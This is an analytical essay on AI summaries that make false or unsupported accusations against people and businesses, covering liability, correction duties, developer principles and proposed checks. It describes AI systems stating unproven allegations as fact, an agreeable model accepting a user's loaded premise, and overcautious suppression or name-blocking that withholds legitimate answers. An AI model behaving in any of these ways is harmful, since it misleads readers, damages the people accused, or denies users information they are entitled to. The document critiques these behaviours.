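BrightEdge, a company that helps businesses appear prominently in search results, analysed hundreds of millions of prompts about clothing, electronics and education. *Google’s AI overviews are 44% more likely to trash your brand* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 2.3% of AI Overviews and 1.6% of ChatGPT's answers were negative about a brand. But ChatGPT was more negative than AI Overviews when the prompt asked for a choice between two products.

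Google called BrightEdge's method flawed and its claims sensational, and described the difference between the two systems as a negligible 1%. It added that overviews reflect what websites say and change with the search. The headline's 44% and Google's 1% describe the same gap, since 2.3% is 44% more than 1.6% but only 0.7 percentage points higher. BrightEdge also has a commercial interest in making brands worry about AI answers.

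More importantly, a negative answer may be true. If a headset breaks after a week, a shopper is better off knowing. BrightEdge's rate implies 23,000 negative answers for every million queries. Applying Xu and colleagues' range of 5.3% to 11% gives a very rough estimate of 1,200 to 2,500 unsupported ones. But this assumes that a negative answer is unsupported as often as a single claim about any subject, which nobody has shown.

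### Who should prevent the harm

Most people don't open the links in an AI summary, and Tarnwick's customers have little reason to, so developers can't count on users to verify what they read. The argument for leaving verification to users is that they know what they plan to do with the answer, and that it would be wasteful to check every sentence as if somebody's career depended on it. An employer who is about to reject Paul Reyes because of an AI summary certainly ought to look further.

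Checking an overview can also be hard work. A reader can find that an overview contradicts its source by opening one page, but to confirm that no source supports a claim, she has to read every source cited. Half of the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected cited eight or more.

Another view is that a developer owes the same care as a publisher, which is close to how the Munich court treated Google. The developer chose to offer answers in its own voice, and only the developer can change how they are written. It can't have an editor read billions of answers, but it may not need to, because automatic checking is practical at a fairly large scale. Xu and colleagues had an inexpensive language model check nearly 100,000 claims, though it is harder to check answers quickly enough for a waiting reader.

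Legal pressure to take such care may have an unwanted effect on readers. In *The Credibility Effect*, Arbel asked 200 Americans recruited online to judge accusations in an imaginary state. Arbel told half of them that false accusers there were likely to be sued and pay substantial damages, and told the other half that this was unlikely. The 186 who passed the attention checks then estimated the probability that each of four accusations was true.

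| Accusation | Weak defamation law | Strict defamation law |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper: an accountant embezzled money | 62.7 | 73.5 |
| Social media: a former employee stole | 51.8 | 59.2 |
| TV news: a contractor paid a bribe | 52.8 | 66.1 |
| Blog: a woman sought compromising information on a mayor | 50.9 | 61.1 |

On average, strict law raised the estimates by 10.4 points, or 19%. Several participants reasoned that a newspaper wouldn't risk a lawsuit by printing something it hadn't checked. This reasoning is sensible if the law makes publishers more careful, but it also makes the remaining false accusations more convincing. The newspaper story offered no evidence against the accountant, yet even under weak law people thought she had probably done it.

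By the formula for expected harm, if strict liability makes readers 19% more likely to believe a claim, it reduces harm only if it also cuts the chance that the claim is false by more than 16% (because 1 − 1/1.19 = 0.16). Automatic checks could probably achieve that, but adding only disclaimers probably would not.

The effect may be much smaller in ordinary life, because Arbel told people about the law just before they read the accusations. In a second study, he asked 200 people in the United States and Britain to rate news reports first and then judge whether the accused could win a lawsuit if the report were false. Claims that seemed easier to sue over also seemed more credible. But a specific accusation may seem both more credible and easier to sue over than a vague one, even if the law doesn't affect what people believe.

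Arbel also found that when the law was strict, people thought worse of someone who didn't sue. This would hurt a dairy that couldn't afford a lawyer. Arbel did not test AI summaries, and it is unclear whether readers would assume a developer had vetted a sentence its system wrote.

A more modest demand is that developers correct a false claim once somebody tells them about it. Nobody can reasonably expect Google to know about Tarnwick's trucks in advance, but after the dairy complains, Google can no longer say it didn't know. The dairy may never find out about the claim, though. The developer also can't take a complaint at its word. If guilty companies are as likely to complain as innocent ones, a complaint is no evidence either way. It should prompt the developer to check the sources rather than delete the sentence automatically.

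European data-protection law goes further for individuals. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations that handle personal data to keep it accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and a person can demand a correction. This duty doesn't depend on whether any reader believed the error. The regulation covers living people but not companies, so if an AI system falsely said that Tarnwick had dismissed Paul Reyes for theft, the regulation could help Reyes but not Tarnwick.

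The duty is awkward to apply to a language model. A shop can correct one line in its customer database, but a model has no single line about Reyes. The false claim may come from patterns spread across the whole model, or from a web page that the system reads again for each question. A filter can stop the claim from appearing without changing the model or the page.

All of these demands could make developers too cautious. The easiest way to avoid false accusations is to make none, and a company that wanted to minimize complaints could try to bring BrightEdge's 2.3% down to zero. Dishonest businesses would benefit most. An AI system that never mentioned scams would also have helped the German company that really was suspected of running one, and whose practices Google's overview attributed to two publishers.

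Blocking a name is just as crude. If a developer stopped its model from discussing Paul Reyes after one complaint, users would also get no answers about anyone else named Paul Reyes, including perhaps a city councillor whose voters want to know his record.

Google already withholds overviews on some sensitive subjects. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all the searches that Xu and colleagues ran, but for only 7.5% of those about politics, even though political overviews were among the best supported. Google may be withholding many good answers about politics, or the political overviews may be well supported because Google withholds the doubtful ones. Across the 19 subjects, the share of searches with an overview was not significantly related to how well supported the claims were, so a developer shouldn't assume that overviews are withheld mainly on the subjects where errors are most common.

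### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish the principles they want their models to follow. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions give no explicit answer. A disputed allegation against a small company is a good example.

The new Model Spec's five main values are faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms. Together, these values favour naming Reyes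 and including the denial, as a professional reporter would.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should also approach questions objectively by default and not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. That matters when someone asks, "How does Tarnwick get away with faking its records?" An agreeable model might accept the accusation and explain how Tarnwick does it.

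OpenAI's rules on privacy are more specific. In the previous version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its model to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information was available online. The model could give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one, and was to use citations "when possible" to validate personal data. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the new version was similar in practice but put more emphasis, at its highest level of authority, on not exposing private information.

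A privacy rule does little against a false accusation, though. The claim that Tarnwick altered its records isn't private information, and asking for citations "when possible" still allows a damaging claim without one. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. The difficult cases here are serious, plausible and unproven accusations.

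In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models from January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith list several things that should affect how much weight Claude gives to a possible harm, including its probability, its severity, how many people it affects and whether it would have happened anyway. This is close to the formula for expected harm, adjusted for what people would otherwise have read. Askell and Carlsmith also hold Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do, so Claude should be more careful about volunteering the allegation to someone who asks where to buy milk than about discussing it with someone who asks whether Tarnwick has ever faced complaints.

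Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to assert only what it believes to be true, and to avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis or misleading implications. The first requirement still allows sincere mistakes. A model that wrongly concludes that the Tarnwick dairy altered its records isn't lying when it says so, just as an honest neighbour can spread a false rumour. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude's confidence to match the evidence, which protects the dairy more because one disputed account can't justify a flat statement of fact.

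They also say that Claude should never treat an unhelpful answer as "an automatically safe choice", and they describe deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy as a form of cowardice. So if an inspector has found that Tarnwick falsified its records, Claude should say so plainly.

These documents describe aims and are weak evidence of what the models do. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution. The principles would be easier to judge if each company published how often its models make unsupported accusations against real people.

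### Practices worth requiring

Keeping "according to" adds only a few words. Small models dropped the speaker from many of the summaries that Park and colleagues tested, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Comments from Arbel's participants suggest that some readers would consider who made a claim when judging it. One participant gave a local businessman's bribery accusation only a 25% chance of being true because the businessman might have wanted revenge over a lost contract. A reader who sees Reyes's name and his dismissal can reason the same way. But these are individual comments, and no experiment has measured how much "according to" changes belief in an AI summary. The attribution also has to be correct, since a false one can discourage readers from checking.

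Developers should also require their systems to check that the cited page supports the claim. The evidence for this is good, because Xu and colleagues showed that cited pages often fail to support the claim and that a language model can detect when this happens. They also found almost no relationship between the credibility of an overview's sources and how well those sources supported its claims (a correlation of about 0.045), so citing more credible sources is unlikely to fix the problem on its own.

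Such a check would sometimes delete true and useful claims. Xu and colleagues' checker flagged 10,816 claims, but up to 5,658 of them may have had support on social media pages it could not read. In the worst case, deleting every flagged claim would have removed slightly more supported claims than unsupported ones. A developer could reduce that loss by letting the checker read every page the system cites. It could also apply the strictest check only to damaging claims about people and organizations, where mistakes do the most harm. The checker would need to treat "Reyes says Tarnwick altered its records" and "Tarnwick altered its records" as different claims. Otherwise it would approve the second when the source supports only the first.

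The same checker could miss a case of mistaken identity. A court record showing that a Paul Reyes was convicted of fraud supports the sentence "Paul Reyes was convicted of fraud", even if the summary is about a different man. If 12 men in the state have that name and the record gives no other details, the chance that it refers to the dispatcher is about 8%. If the record names a town where only two of them live, including the dispatcher, the chance rises to 50%, which is still far too low for an accusation of fraud. A sensible rule would require enough matching details, such as employer, age and town, to leave only one likely person.

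When a name remains ambiguous, the system can ask the user which person she means. According to Mowshowitz, under OpenAI's new Spec the model should seek clarification where needed and, if possible, cover the different things an ambiguous question might mean. With names, covering every possibility can do harm. An employer who asks about Paul Reyes the dispatcher and also reads about a fraudster with the same name may wonder whether they are the same man. Asking first avoids this and takes the user only a few seconds.

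It seems obvious that graver accusations should need stronger sources, but the reasoning has a complication. Let G be what a reader gains from hearing a true accusation and L what the accused loses from a false one, both measured in the same units. Stating the accusation does more good than harm on average if

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,L \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

For a claim that Tarnwick delivers late, G and L might both be 2, so the system could state it if the chance of error were below 50%. For a claim that Tarnwick falsifies safety records, G might be 10 and L 90, so the chance of error would have to be below 10%.

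But grave accusations are often the ones people most need to hear. If the milk could make a baby seriously ill, G might be 90 as well, and the threshold would return to 50%, so gravity alone doesn't justify silence. The system can also attribute the allegation to Reyes and include the company's denial. A worried parent then learns enough to buy other milk for a while, and Tarnwick suffers less than it would if the system stated the allegation as fact. Developers should require strong sources before a system states a grave accusation as fact, but not before it reports that someone has made one.

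Stronger sources reduce only one kind of error, because a system can still misreport a reliable source. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the source is wrong and, borrowing Xu and colleagues' rate, an 11% chance that the summary goes beyond it. The chance of at least one of these errors is about 20%. Using a source with a 2% chance of being wrong lowers that to about 13%. To reduce it much further, the developer also has to check the summary against the source.

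Finally, a correction should apply to all users. If a developer fixes the answer only for the person who complained, or blocks only one exact sentence, the system can still repeat the claim to other users or in other words. Similar claims reportedly reappeared after the Munich publishers and Keene complained. After a correction, a developer should test many versions of the question, in several languages, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model.

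People who have already read the false claim are harder to help. The *Courier* doesn't know who read a particular story, but a developer that stores conversations could find the ones in which its system accused Tarnwick and add a correction to each. It would have to search users' private conversations, which some users would resent. The correction would also remind people of an accusation they might have forgotten, and the evidence on whether corrections fully undo a false accusation is mixed. Before adding corrections for everyone, a developer could run a small trial comparing what readers think of the accused a week later, with and without the correction.
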